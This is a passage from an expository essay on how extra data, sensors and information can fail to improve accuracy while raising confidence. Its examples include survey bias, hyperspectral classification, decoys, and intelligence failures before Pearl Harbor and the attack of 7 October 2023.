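*N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of cases recorded. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the cases vary. The "data defect correlation", *r*, measures how strongly a case's chance of being in the data depends on its value. It is zero when the two are unrelated. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct.

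Suppose 200 of a region's 1,000 villages are flooded. A satellite photographs 90% of the dry villages but only half of the flooded ones, because floods tend to come with cloud. It records 820 villages, 100 of them flooded, and so puts the flooded share at 12% instead of the true 20%. In Meng's terms, *r* is −0.42, the middle factor is 0.47 and σ is 0.4, and their product is the error of about −8 percentage points. A random check of 26 villages would typically be about as accurate as the satellite's record of 820.

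Even a tiny *r* greatly reduces accuracy when the population is large. Meng used polling data from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate an *r* of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In an even race, the estimate would be off by about 2.5 points, while the textbook margin of error would be ±0.06 points.

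Random sampling avoids this because it makes *r* shrink as the population grows. When people or circumstances decide which cases get recorded, *r* may not shrink. If it doesn't, the error relative to the textbook margin grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

Estimating *r* requires data from outside the sample, because the sample has no record of the missing cases. Such data existed for the US vaccination campaign of 2021, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses while three surveys were asking people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) compared the surveys with the CDC's count.

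| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a week | 4.2 points |

*Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (Harvard Gazette, 2021) reports that at the end of May, the largest survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC put it at 53%. In April, the survey's estimate from a quarter of a million weekly responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves, but the largest survey's margins were too narrow to see on a chart and did not include it.

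The CDC's count was imperfect, but even a 5% error in it would leave the Delphi–Facebook survey 14 to 20 points off. Bradley and colleagues also found that adjusting the samples did not solve the problem. The Delphi–Facebook team reweighted its respondents by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race but still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment, drawing its panel from postal addresses and giving tablets and internet access to members who had none.

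A biased instrument can still help detect changes if its bias stays constant, and the Delphi–Facebook team had said its survey was meant for comparisons, not exact levels. But the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Its ranking of the states by uptake also agreed poorly with the CDC's in March, with a correlation of 0.31, though the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

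*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributes the paradox to error bars that count sampling error but not bias. On this view, the data misleads only when someone attaches the wrong margin of error to it. The post also correctly notes that a sample of 99% of a population would have almost no error even if the selection were somewhat biased. A register of every bridge in a country may be that complete, but sensor coverage in a war or a disaster rarely is.

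Military data have their own selection effects. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists deception, social media and the uneven availability of sensors among the factors that skew what commanders see. Its researchers add that combat data are scarce, which limits how well an AI system can predict what happens in a war. They suggest that traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of context, can sometimes be more valuable.

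### More channels and too few examples

Extra data can mean more measurements of each case, as well as more sensors or more cases, and the added measurements can make a classifier less accurate. Hyperspectral cameras, for example, record hundreds of narrow colour bands for every spot on the ground. Each band might help to tell wheat from barley or a tank from a bush, but a model has to learn which bands matter from labelled examples.

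A simple program can classify two crops by averaging the labelled examples of each and assigning each new spot to the closer average. If the crops differ in only one band, by two standard deviations, and the program uses only that band, it is right about 83% of the time with ten labelled examples. Adding 99 bands of pure noise lowers its accuracy to about 61%, because the averages now contain 99 chance differences that the program can't distinguish from the real one. With 1,000 labelled examples, the chance differences shrink and accuracy returns to about 83%.

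Engineers call this the Hughes phenomenon, after a 1968 paper by G. F. Hughes. The usual remedies are to discard bands, compress them into a few combinations, or get more labelled samples. Getting more is difficult, and *MBTI* (2026) describes labelled hyperspectral samples as persistently scarce.

Pretrained models are another way around the problem. They learn the general structure of hyperspectral images from large unlabelled collections, and developers then adapt them with a few labelled examples. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that such models can match others trained on substantially larger labelled sets. But the gains vary a lot. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Hyperspectral Foundation Models* (2026), pretrained features improved a model's score by 12% on one dataset when it was trained on a tenth of the data. On another dataset, the model without pretrained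 features did better with a tenth and with a quarter of the data.

Elbarz, Bourriz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation models for hyperspectral image classification*, adapted three pretrained models to recognise cereal fields in one part of Morocco and tested them in another, with a different climate and an image from a different satellite. The models classified 93.5%, 62.6% and 34.5% of pixels correctly. The weakest labelled almost everything as cereal and, after accounting for that, did no better than chance. A smaller version of the best model, with 1.4 million parameters instead of 88 million, reached 91% without any pretraining.

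The team also varied how much of the surrounding image the small model received with each pixel. Patches 28 pixels wide gave the best accuracy on the validation data, 87%, but this fell to 37% in the new region, where patches three pixels wide did best. Elbarz and colleagues attribute this partly to background noise in the larger patches and partly to their overlap with the training data, which inflated the validation score.

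Pretraining has therefore weakened the Hughes effect but not removed it. Hyperspectral models still lag behind those for ordinary photographs, according to *HyperSAM* (2026). A buyer can't tell which kind of model they have until they test it on labelled examples from where they will use it, and those examples are the scarcest.

### Decoys

Cloud can hide flooded villages, but an enemy who knows which sensors are in use can deliberately hide some things and display others. Hamas did both before its attack on Israel in October 2023.

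Suppose a fifth of the sites in an area contain a tank. An image-recognition model flags 90% of the sites with tanks and 10% of those without, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of a tank from 20% to 69%. If satellites take three separate images and the model flags all of them, the probability rises to 99.5%.

Now the enemy puts inflatable tanks at half of the empty sites, and the model flags these as often as it flags real ones. The likelihood ratio of a single flag falls to 1.8, and the probability of a tank is 31%. More images barely help, because the decoys look like tanks from every angle. With decoys at half of the empty sites, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, and the probability can't exceed 33%. An analyst who doesn't know about the decoys will still compute 99.5%, and will become more confident with each image.

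If the enemy also hides half the real tanks well enough to halve the model's detection rate, a flag becomes slight evidence that no tank is there. The model works as it did on the test range, but its accuracy was measured at sites where nobody had tried to fool it.

A different kind of sensor can help expose decoys. If a thermal sensor registers heat from 90% of real tanks but only 10% of decoys and empty sites, one flagged image and one warm reading together raise the probability of a real tank to 80%. But if the enemy puts heaters in the decoys, the figure falls back to 33%. Each new kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, but the enemy can still respond. Hall and Steinberg noted in 2001 that researchers had applied game theory to opponents who adapt, with limited success in realistic tactical situations.

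### What independent sensors add

The basic case for fusing data from independent sensors still holds. If each sensor is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent sensors is right 97.2% of the time, and a vote of five is right 99.1% of the time. If the sensors all share one reading 30% of the time and are independent otherwise, a vote of three is right 95% of the time. That is still half as many errors as one sensor makes, but adding more sensors cannot raise accuracy above 97%.

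Sensors of different kinds are more likely to have independent errors than sensors of the same kind. Fog blinds a camera but hardly affects radar, and a gauge clogged with silt has no effect on a weather forecast. A detection by one sensor can also show operators where to point another.

Buyers can use this to compare purchases. Ten sensors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.70 independent ones, and an eleventh of the same kind would raise this to 2.75. A different kind of instrument, with independent errors twice as large, would raise it to 2.95, so the less accurate instrument adds about five times as much.

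## Signals, noise and mental models in intelligence failures

Even accurate and independent readings need someone to interpret them. After a surprise attack, investigators usually find that the victim already had evidence of it, but they disagree about the lesson. More evidence of the same kind would probably not have helped if analysts misread what they had, but better collection might have helped if that evidence looks clear only in hindsight.

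### Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, asked why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. To explain this, Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to an event, from noise, the mass of other evidence around it. The signals included decoded cables and ship movements, but they reached Washington among many conflicting or mistaken reports. "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," Wohlstetter wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

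Much of the noise was accurate. Some reports pointed to a Japanese advance southward, and Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Those reports were noise only to someone trying to predict an attack on Hawaii, so nobody could have filtered them out without already knowing to look there.

The signals were also scattered among several government agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some, secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre had all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, thought the main danger was "a poverty of expectations", meaning that people watch for familiar threats instead of likely ones. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints a passage in which Schelling adds that people rarely act until they are sure the occasion calls for it, and by then it is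 usually too late.

One signal before the attack on Pearl Harbor was that the Japanese carriers stopped using their radios, which US naval intelligence took to mean that they were in home waters. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reworked the case using Bayes' rule and found that the silence carried considerable information. They also argue that this kind of reasoning could have helped leaders because the consequences of an attack were so serious, even though each possible attack had a fairly low probability. The river town that evacuated at a 20% chance of a flood also faced an unlikely but serious threat.

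### Alarms from a hundred streams

If an analyst sets an alarm to go off at the slightest oddity, noise will set it off too. Suppose that each stream of intelligence, such as an intercept station or a camera, gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary nights, independently of the others. With ten streams, the duty officer gets at least one false alarm on 9.6% of ordinary nights (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 100 streams, that rises to 63%.

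The officer can raise the threshold until each stream gives a false alarm on only one night in a thousand, but will then miss some real warnings. To see how many, suppose that only one stream would respond to an attack. Its readings follow a bell curve on ordinary nights, and an attack would raise them by three standard deviations.

| Streams | False alarms per stream | Nights with at least one false alarm | Chance that the useful stream catches the attack |
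|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 46% |

The higher threshold gives the officer with 100 streams about as many nights without a false alarm as the officer with ten, but the one useful stream is now more likely to miss an attack than detect it. The 90 extra streams have made the warning worse. An ideal Bayesian would avoid this by weighting each stream according to how informative it is, but a duty officer can't do that because no such attack has happened before, so nobody knows how one would change each stream.

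Looking for alarms that coincide is more promising. If 100 independent streams each give a false alarm on 1% of nights, five or more will give one on the same night only about once every 290 nights. An officer who sees five alarms at once should take them seriously, provided the streams are independent.

### Mosaics and diagnoses

Intelligence agencies have partly justified their large collection systems with what is often called the mosaic theory, the idea that analysts assemble small pieces of information until a clear picture emerges. On this view, accuracy depends mainly on having enough pieces. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer disputed this in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter of a book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. He argued that many pieces fit several pictures, so analysts tend to form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit it.

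An analyst's picture of a situation comes from a mental model, the set of assumptions through which the analyst selects and interprets evidence. How much the model matters depends on the question. Judging whether an army division is ready for combat is what Heuer calls data-driven analysis. Analysts broadly agree on which facts matter and how to combine them, so an accurate answer depends mostly on accurate and complete data. Judging what a foreign leader will do next is conceptually driven. Analysts have few tested theories to guide them, and two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same reports.

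Heuer also sorted new information by its effect on accuracy. Most of what analysts receive either adds detail about factors they have already considered or concerns factors that make little difference. This information hardly improves their judgments but makes them more confident, as it did with racing tipsters in one experiment. Accuracy improves when analysts learn that they had the wrong value for an important factor or were wrong about which factors are important.

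Analysts aren't good at seeing their own mental models. In another experiment, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price gains of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they gave to each factor. A statistical model fitted to the predictions described their reasoning better than their own explanations did. Researchers in at least eight studies of this type found the same thing. The experts believed they were weighing many factors when they were mostly relying on a few.

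Mental models are also hard to correct. People easily absorb information that fits their beliefs, and they tend to overlook or explain away the rest without noticing. Intelligence analysts seldom get clear feedback, because even when a forecast comes true, the reason may not be the one the analyst had in mind.

Heuer preferred to compare intelligence work to medical diagnosis. A doctor forms several hypotheses from the symptoms and then orders the tests that best tell them apart. In one series of experiments, medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly, rather than on forming and testing hypotheses, made less accurate diagnoses than average.

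This argument is stronger against some sensors than others. A satellite that counts tanks helps answer a data-driven question, and a second satellite that can see other garages may well improve the count. The mosaic theory goes wrong when someone expects to learn from the count what the tanks are for.

### Two Israeli surprises

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence assumed that the neighbouring Arab states would not attack while they had no hope of defeating Israel, an assumption Israelis now call the conception. Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, did not need to expect outright victory because he wanted a limited war that would regain ground along the Suez Canal and force negotiations. The Israelis had received warnings and had even debated calling up the reserves. The Agranat Commission, a government inquiry, examined the failure,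 and Israeli intelligence later created a devil's advocate unit to challenge prevailing views.

Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas broke out of Gaza. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to Israeli figures. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that about 5,000 people crossed the border. The army's Southern Command had planned for an incursion by about 70 people at worst.

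Israel's intelligence services had discovered an outline of the attack plan in 2018, and military intelligence had obtained a detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. The plan was to overrun the army division that guards the Gaza border and then attack Israeli territory. Hamas held exercises to practise capturing communities and bases.

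Most of the senior officers who discussed the Jericho Wall plan thought it was a guide to building up Hamas's forces. One page of a roughly 60-page Southern Command document from November 2022 mentioned a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Some officers who reviewed the plan in the year before Hamas attacked didn't know that its core dated from 2018, so they missed the evidence that Hamas had been working on it for years. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan after the war had begun.

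Two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out its attack plan. One of them, known publicly as V., wrote to senior intelligence officers in late September or early October 2023 that the attack was "no longer a plan only on paper". Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote this email and a lieutenant colonel's response to V.'s warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers monitoring the border cameras also raised the alarm. Hanauer and Connell, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, conclude that analysts had connected the evidence and that leaders were unwilling to see the connections.

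The Israeli army's Southern Command set up "red teams" to question whether Hamas was really deterred, but at the end of September 2023 they largely endorsed the prevailing view. They reported that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation.

In February 2025, the army published its own investigations. They identified at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack, according to Zitun, but one investigation also found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the event in advance. That finding is hard to reconcile with V.'s emails. It may be true in a narrow sense, because V. knew what Hamas had rehearsed but not when it would attack.

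### The night of 6 October 2023

Military censors released further details in November 2026. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, report that at least five separate warning signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command during the night:

- Someone activated dozens of SIM cards across Gaza.
- Hamas's rocket units moved in unusual ways.
- Its anti-tank units changed their deployment.
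- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
- There was activity at an emergency tunnel that Hamas had prepared for its military chief, Mohammed Deif.

Baruch's Hebrew report, *Two More Signs Before the October 7 Massacre Revealed* (2026), explains that censors had already cleared for publication the details about the rocket preparations and the SIM cards, 45 of them Israeli. The details about the anti-tank units and the tunnels were new. Eyal and Ben Kimon's English article reports that Israeli intelligence detected Deif going underground, but their Hebrew version, *Now It Can Be Published* (2026), adds that nobody identified him with certainty.

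Israeli officers responded by collecting more data. According to NEWSru.co.il's *The IDF Admitted* (2026), the army sent an extra reconnaissance drone to Gaza, and the security service Shin Bet sent a team south to use its advanced technical equipment. Israelis watched on a live drone feed as a Hamas fighter pulled the tarpaulin off a rocket launcher. At about 3 a.m., the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, concluded that Hamas's elite force was behaving as usual and that nothing suggested an imminent event. The attack began about three and a half hours later.

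Officials considered the signs one at a time and found a reassuring explanation for each, according to Eyal and Ben Kimon. The Yeshiva World's *MISSED IN THE DARK* reports that the army read them as routine activity or a Hamas exercise. Finkelman had foreseen this mistake at a meeting in July 2022, when he concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised an attack as a drill or if Israel thought Hamas was preparing out of fear of an Israeli attack. Zitun reports that Finkelman made both mistakes himself that night.

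### What five signs are worth

The combined strength of several warning signs depends heavily on whether they had separate causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack comes on one night in a thousand, and that each of five signs appears on 60% of the nights before an attack and on 20% of other nights. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so one sign raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, which few commanders would act on. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability to about 20%.

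An officer can consider the signs one by one, as long as each result is carried forward to the next. The probability then climbs from 0.3% after the first sign to 0.9%, 2.6%, 7.5% and finally 20%. An officer who makes the mistake of going back to 0.1% before each new sign will arrive at 0.3% five times, explain away every sign, and end the night no more worried than at the start.

But one cause may have produced all five signs. Suppose Hamas holds an exercise on 2% of nights, and each sign is as likely on those nights as before an attack. Then the five signs raise the probability of an attack to only 4%. More signs of the same type can't raise it above 4.8%, because exercises produce the same signs and happen 20 times as often as attacks.

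| Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One sign | 0.3% |
| Five signs with separate causes | 20% |
| Five signs that an exercise could also cause | 4% |
| The same five, and a sixth that exercises rarely cause | 29% |

The sixth sign in the table is ten times as likely before an attack as on any other night, including a night with an exercise. It is stronger evidence of an attack than the first five together, which supports Heuer's advice to collect whatever best separates the hypotheses. Activity at Deif's emergency tunnel could have been such a sign if Hamas didn't use the tunnel during exercises. Israel hasn't published how often Hamas had used it before.

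The officers' interpretation was therefore more defensible than it looks today. SIM card activations had accompanied earlier Hamas exercises, and a single exercise was a far more plausible explanation for all the signs than five unrelated coincidences.

Even a 4% chance of attack can justify going on alert. If a surprise attack would do 100 times as much harm as a night on alert, and the alert would prevent that harm, the alert is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1%. At 4%, about 24 of every 25 such alerts would prove unnecessary. The army reportedly did raise its alert level that night, but only in the air and at sea, because commanders feared that Hamas would notice movements on the ground.

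### Competing explanations

The fullest official diagnosis came in November 2025 from a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman. It reviewed 25 of the army's internal inquiries and interviewed about 80 people. Israel National News lists the six causes it identified:

1. The army's idea of Hamas did not match reality.
2. Military intelligence misunderstood the threat and failed to give sufficient warning.
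3. Officers did not engage with the Jericho Wall plan.
4. The army had a flawed organisational and operational culture.
5. The army's forces had long been a poor match for the threats it had defined.
6. Commanders made poor decisions and deployed forces badly on the night.

The surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information", according to a summary quoted in *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025). The panel believed that the army's information could and should have led to an alert if analysts had handled it properly. However, the panel examined only the army, not its dealings with politicians or Shin Bet.

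Scholars disagreed about the causes of such failures long before 2023, and the political scientist Erik Dahl sorts them into three schools. The traditional school blames human psychology and considers surprise largely unavoidable. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that major warning failures came mainly from leaders' psychology and that reorganising intelligence agencies could not prevent them. On this view, analysts often find the relevant data, but leaders don't believe them. Hanauer and Connell's account of October 7 fits this pattern well, since V.'s superiors had the warning in writing. It fits less well at the top of the army, because nobody had shown Halevi the plan he is supposed to have dismissed.

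Reformists blame organisations, and the gap in Halevi's knowledge is good evidence for their view. On the night of the attack, Shin Bet sent intelligence to the army in WhatsApp messages that nobody properly passed up the chain of command. Hanauer and Connell also criticise the army for its rigid hierarchy, for disregarding female analysts and border observers, and for neglecting formal methods of testing assumptions. Such methods might not have been enough, because the red teams agreed with the prevailing view. The permanent devil's advocate unit did better, reportedly issuing four warnings of a coming confrontation in the three weeks before the attack.

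Dahl's contrarian school holds that the problem is often too little collection. The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite has argued that the decisive signals may never have reached the victim. Levite points out that after an attack, people search the files and pick out anything that resembles what happened, even if it predicted nothing at the time. Evidence from October 7 also supports this view. Israel had moved intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. It had reportedly stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year earlier, and Hamas planners are said to have used wired telephones to avoid interception. According to Ynetnews, Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in 2022 and 2023, and neither Shin Bet nor military intelligence noticed at the time.

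Levite and the Turgeman panel can both be right. Israel had excellent evidence of what Hamas could do, including a written plan and recordings of rehearsals, but little evidence of what its leaders intended to do or when. Another report of a rehearsal would have added little, but an agent who knew Sinwar's intentions, or a single intercepted order, might have added a great deal.

Technology may have obscured this difference. Roni Numa, the retired general in charge of a separate review of Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that he was shocked to learn some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, Israel National News reports. Such software can transcribe far more calls than people can, but a transcript doesn't show whether a fighter was boasting, joking or passing on an order. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025)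 reports that the army's investigators also found nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

Some critics think intelligence gets too much of the blame. Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had neglected its traditional dawn alert, in which soldiers at every post are up and ready at first light. The attack came at about that time. Soldiers lose some sleep every day to a dawn alert, but it doesn't depend on advance warning, so it is a partial substitute for better sensors.

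### Warnings that worked

All these explanations draw on cases in which warning failed, so they can't show how often the same habits succeed. In the earlier example, all five signs would appear together on about 195 of 100,000 nights, and an attack would follow on 8 of those 195. A historian of surprise attacks would study the 8, see that officers had attributed the signs to an exercise each time, and conclude that the officers had missed a clear warning. Historians would rarely write about the other 187 nights, when the officers were right not to expect an attack.

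A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a country detects preparations and reinforces its border, the enemy may notice and call off the attack, and commanders then trust the next warning less. Scholars call this the warning paradox. Some reports suggest that it happened in 2023, when Hamas supposedly planned to attack at Passover and cancelled after noticing changes in Israeli deployments. According to Zitun, the Israeli army's investigators found instead that Hamas had postponed the attack to get its elite force ready. If they are right, Israel's precautions that spring did not cause the postponement.

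Betts also stressed in a later book that US intelligence has had substantial successes despite its well-publicised blunders. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a success in which extra collection clearly mattered. In September, US intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because analysts thought the Soviets were unlikely to take the risk and wrongly believed that they had never placed such weapons outside their own territory. Agents and refugees did report missiles, but thousands of similar reports had arrived before there were any missiles on the island, according to Knowt's *US Intelligence in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a set of study notes, so the few true ones were hard to believe.

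On 14 October, a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in western Cuba, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. The photographs corrected a wrong mental model in time for him to choose a response before the missiles were ready. Almost nothing else looks like a Soviet missile site, so the photographs had a very high likelihood ratio. Whether the missiles were there was also a data-driven question, which could be answered with photographs.

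Leaders nearly missed this chance by collecting too little. The administration had kept U-2s away from western Cuba for about five weeks because it feared the diplomatic trouble that losing a plane would cause. Holland (2005) calls the result a "photo gap" that delayed discovery of the missiles. Heitchue (2022) credits the photographs with finding the missiles, but adds that the intelligence that made a difference to Kennedy also came from agents, refugees, intercepts and open sources. No photograph could show why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the missiles or what he would do if Kennedy demanded their removal, and Kennedy's advisers argued about both for days.

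## Why confidence grows faster than accuracy

In psychological studies since the 1960s, experts became more confident as they received more information, but their accuracy rose much less, and sometimes not at all. Researchers gave them the information in instalments and asked for a new judgment, and how confident they were in it, after each one. The results contradict the fourth step in the argument for more data, that people become surer only as they become more often right.

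### Overconfidence and error

People are overconfident when their confidence exceeds their accuracy, however often they are right. A doctor who gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right but claims to be certain of all of them is overconfident, while a racing tipster who names the winner of one race in five isn't if they give each pick a 20% chance.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three things that researchers call "overconfidence." People may overestimate how well they did, overrate themselves relative to others, or be too certain that their beliefs are accurate. The third, which Moore and Healy call overprecision, matters most for someone judging what sensor data means.

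Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) point out in *A Little Learning*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, that confidence may determine whether people gather more information and whether they act boldly or tentatively. An overconfident officer may therefore stop gathering information too soon.

### Horses, patients and football teams

The best-known of these experiments comes from *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, an unpublished talk that Slovic gave at a finance conference in 1973. The experiment involved eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past records.

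Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables from a standard racing chart, such as the weight the horse would carry, the jockey's record and the days since the horse last ran. They picked the five they would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then received data from 40 past races, with the names removed so that nobody could recognise a race. For each race they ranked the likely top five horses four times, using 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of their chosen variables, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100% each time.

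There were ten horses in each race, so a random guess would pick the winner 10% of the time. With five variables, the handicappers picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%, as Collins reports in *Additional information*. They still picked 17% with ten variables and with 40, but they expected to pick 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40. All eight handicappers became more confident as they received more variables, but three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same.

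The handicappers also became less consistent: when they judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more if they had more variables. Slovic describes this in a passage from the talk, reprinted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on a website for financial traders.

Confidence of this kind can cost money even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a bookmaker offers 4 to 1 on every pick, so a winning $1 bet returns $5. With five variables, a handicapper puts the chance of winning at 19%, expects to lose 5 cents and declines the bet. With 40 variables, the same handicapper puts the chance at 30%, expects to gain 50 cents and takes it. The true chance is 17% in both cases, so the bet loses 15 cents on average.

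Stuart Oskamp had found a similar pattern in 1965 with 32 psychologists of varying experience. According to Heuer's chapter for the CIA, they read the case file of one fairly normal person in four parts, each covering a period of the person's life. After each part they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved. Because all 32 judged the same person, the study can't show whether their accuracy would have improved more with someone easier to judge.

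*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies. *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011) gives the figures for one, in which college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing which teams were playing. They started with six performance measures for each team, such as average yards gained, and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%, so the gap between the two grew from 5 points to 12.

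The Health Care Blog describes the accuracy as unchanged, which understates the benefit of the extra measures. The experts' accuracy rose from 63% to 67%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so their margin over chance grew from 13 points to 17, an improvement of nearly a third. Their confidence rose 11 points, of which the gain in accuracy justified about 4.

### When a new fact displaces a better one

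Extra information can also lower accuracy. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone received statistics such as win records and the half-time score, and half also learned the teams' names. Basketball fans who knew the names were more confident and believed the names helped them. But people who knew the names relied less on the statistics and predicted less accurately, partly because they tended to back familiar teams against the odds. In a final experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money.

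A name can be a useful cue. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football predicted English matches almost as well as English students did. The Turkish students mostly chose the team or city they had heard of, and famous clubs tend to win. In the basketball experiments, participants already had the half-time score and the win record, which are much better guides than fame. Seeing the names made their predictions worse because they gave those better guides less weight.

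Attention to detail may have a similar effect. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants, in which people who made detailed predictions about sports events became worse at predicting who would win.

### Confident before any evidence

Fischhoff and Slovic set out to show that a small, useless amount of learning makes people overconfident. In their first experiment, 52 people spent five minutes studying ten handwritten samples of the same Latin sentence, half by Americans and half by Europeans. Some saw labels showing where each writer came from. Everyone then classified ten new samples and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right.

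The researchers had chosen samples that they thought nobody could learn to tell apart, but the people who saw labels learned to do it, getting 77% right with an average confidence of 75%. The results were similar when participants diagnosed ulcers as benign or malignant from seven signs. The researchers then tried harder tasks: predicting share prices from charts, picking the winner from the first three horses in a race, and telling European children's drawings from Asian ones. They also repeated the drawings task with a warning that it might be impossible.

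| Task | Right, with labels | Confidence, with labels | Right, no labels | Confidence, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77% | 75% | 53% | 65% |
| Ulcers | 76% | 70% | 59% | 60% |
| Share prices | 49% | 64% | 44% | 67% |
| Horse races | 42% | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| Children's drawings | 54% | 67% | 52% | 68% |
| Drawings, with warning | 58% | 63% | 46% | 63% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time in the horse races and half the time in the other tasks. People who saw no labels were 60% to 68% confident in every task, including those in which they did no better than chance. The warning invited anyone who felt totally uncertain to answer 50% to every question, but only 6 of 76 people did. In another experiment, the researchers generated election results at random and asked people to predict the next one from the records. Depending on the version, half the participants gave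 odds of at least 2 to 1, and in one group at least 5 to 1, that they were right, although the correct odds were even.

In the harder tasks, the labels did not increase accuracy or overconfidence. People were already too confident, and they remained so when the researchers dropped the study session. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that merely seeing a task they can understand leads people to think they have some skill at it.

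This finding complicates any claim that information causes overconfidence. Someone who reports 65% confidence on every task will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so a researcher who picks hard tasks will find a lot of overconfidence. But this doesn't explain why the same handicappers, judging the same races, went from 19% confidence to over 30% as they got more information.

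### Where the extra confidence comes from

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use extra information. As the stock analysts in the previous section showed, experts often believe they are weighing many factors when they rely on a few. One possible reason, quoted in Heuer's chapter for the CIA, is that experts remember having attended to each factor at some point but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at a time.

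The handicappers' inconsistency fits this account. Someone who combined 40 variables by a fixed rule would have ranked the horses the same way both times. Instead, the rankings shifted more as the number of variables grew, perhaps because the handicappers focused on different ones each time. Experiments in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) also fit this account, since people decided with less information than they had expected to need.

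Another cause is repeated information. The sheets in the horse-racing task listed each horse's starts, wins and win percentage. The percentage follows from the other two numbers, and prize money depends largely on wins, so several figures reflect the same good record. A little double counting would be enough to produce figures like those of Slovic's handicappers. In a ten-horse race, a person with no other information would give each horse a 10% chance. Evidence that correctly raises this to 17% has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and a person who counts it twice will arrive at 27%.

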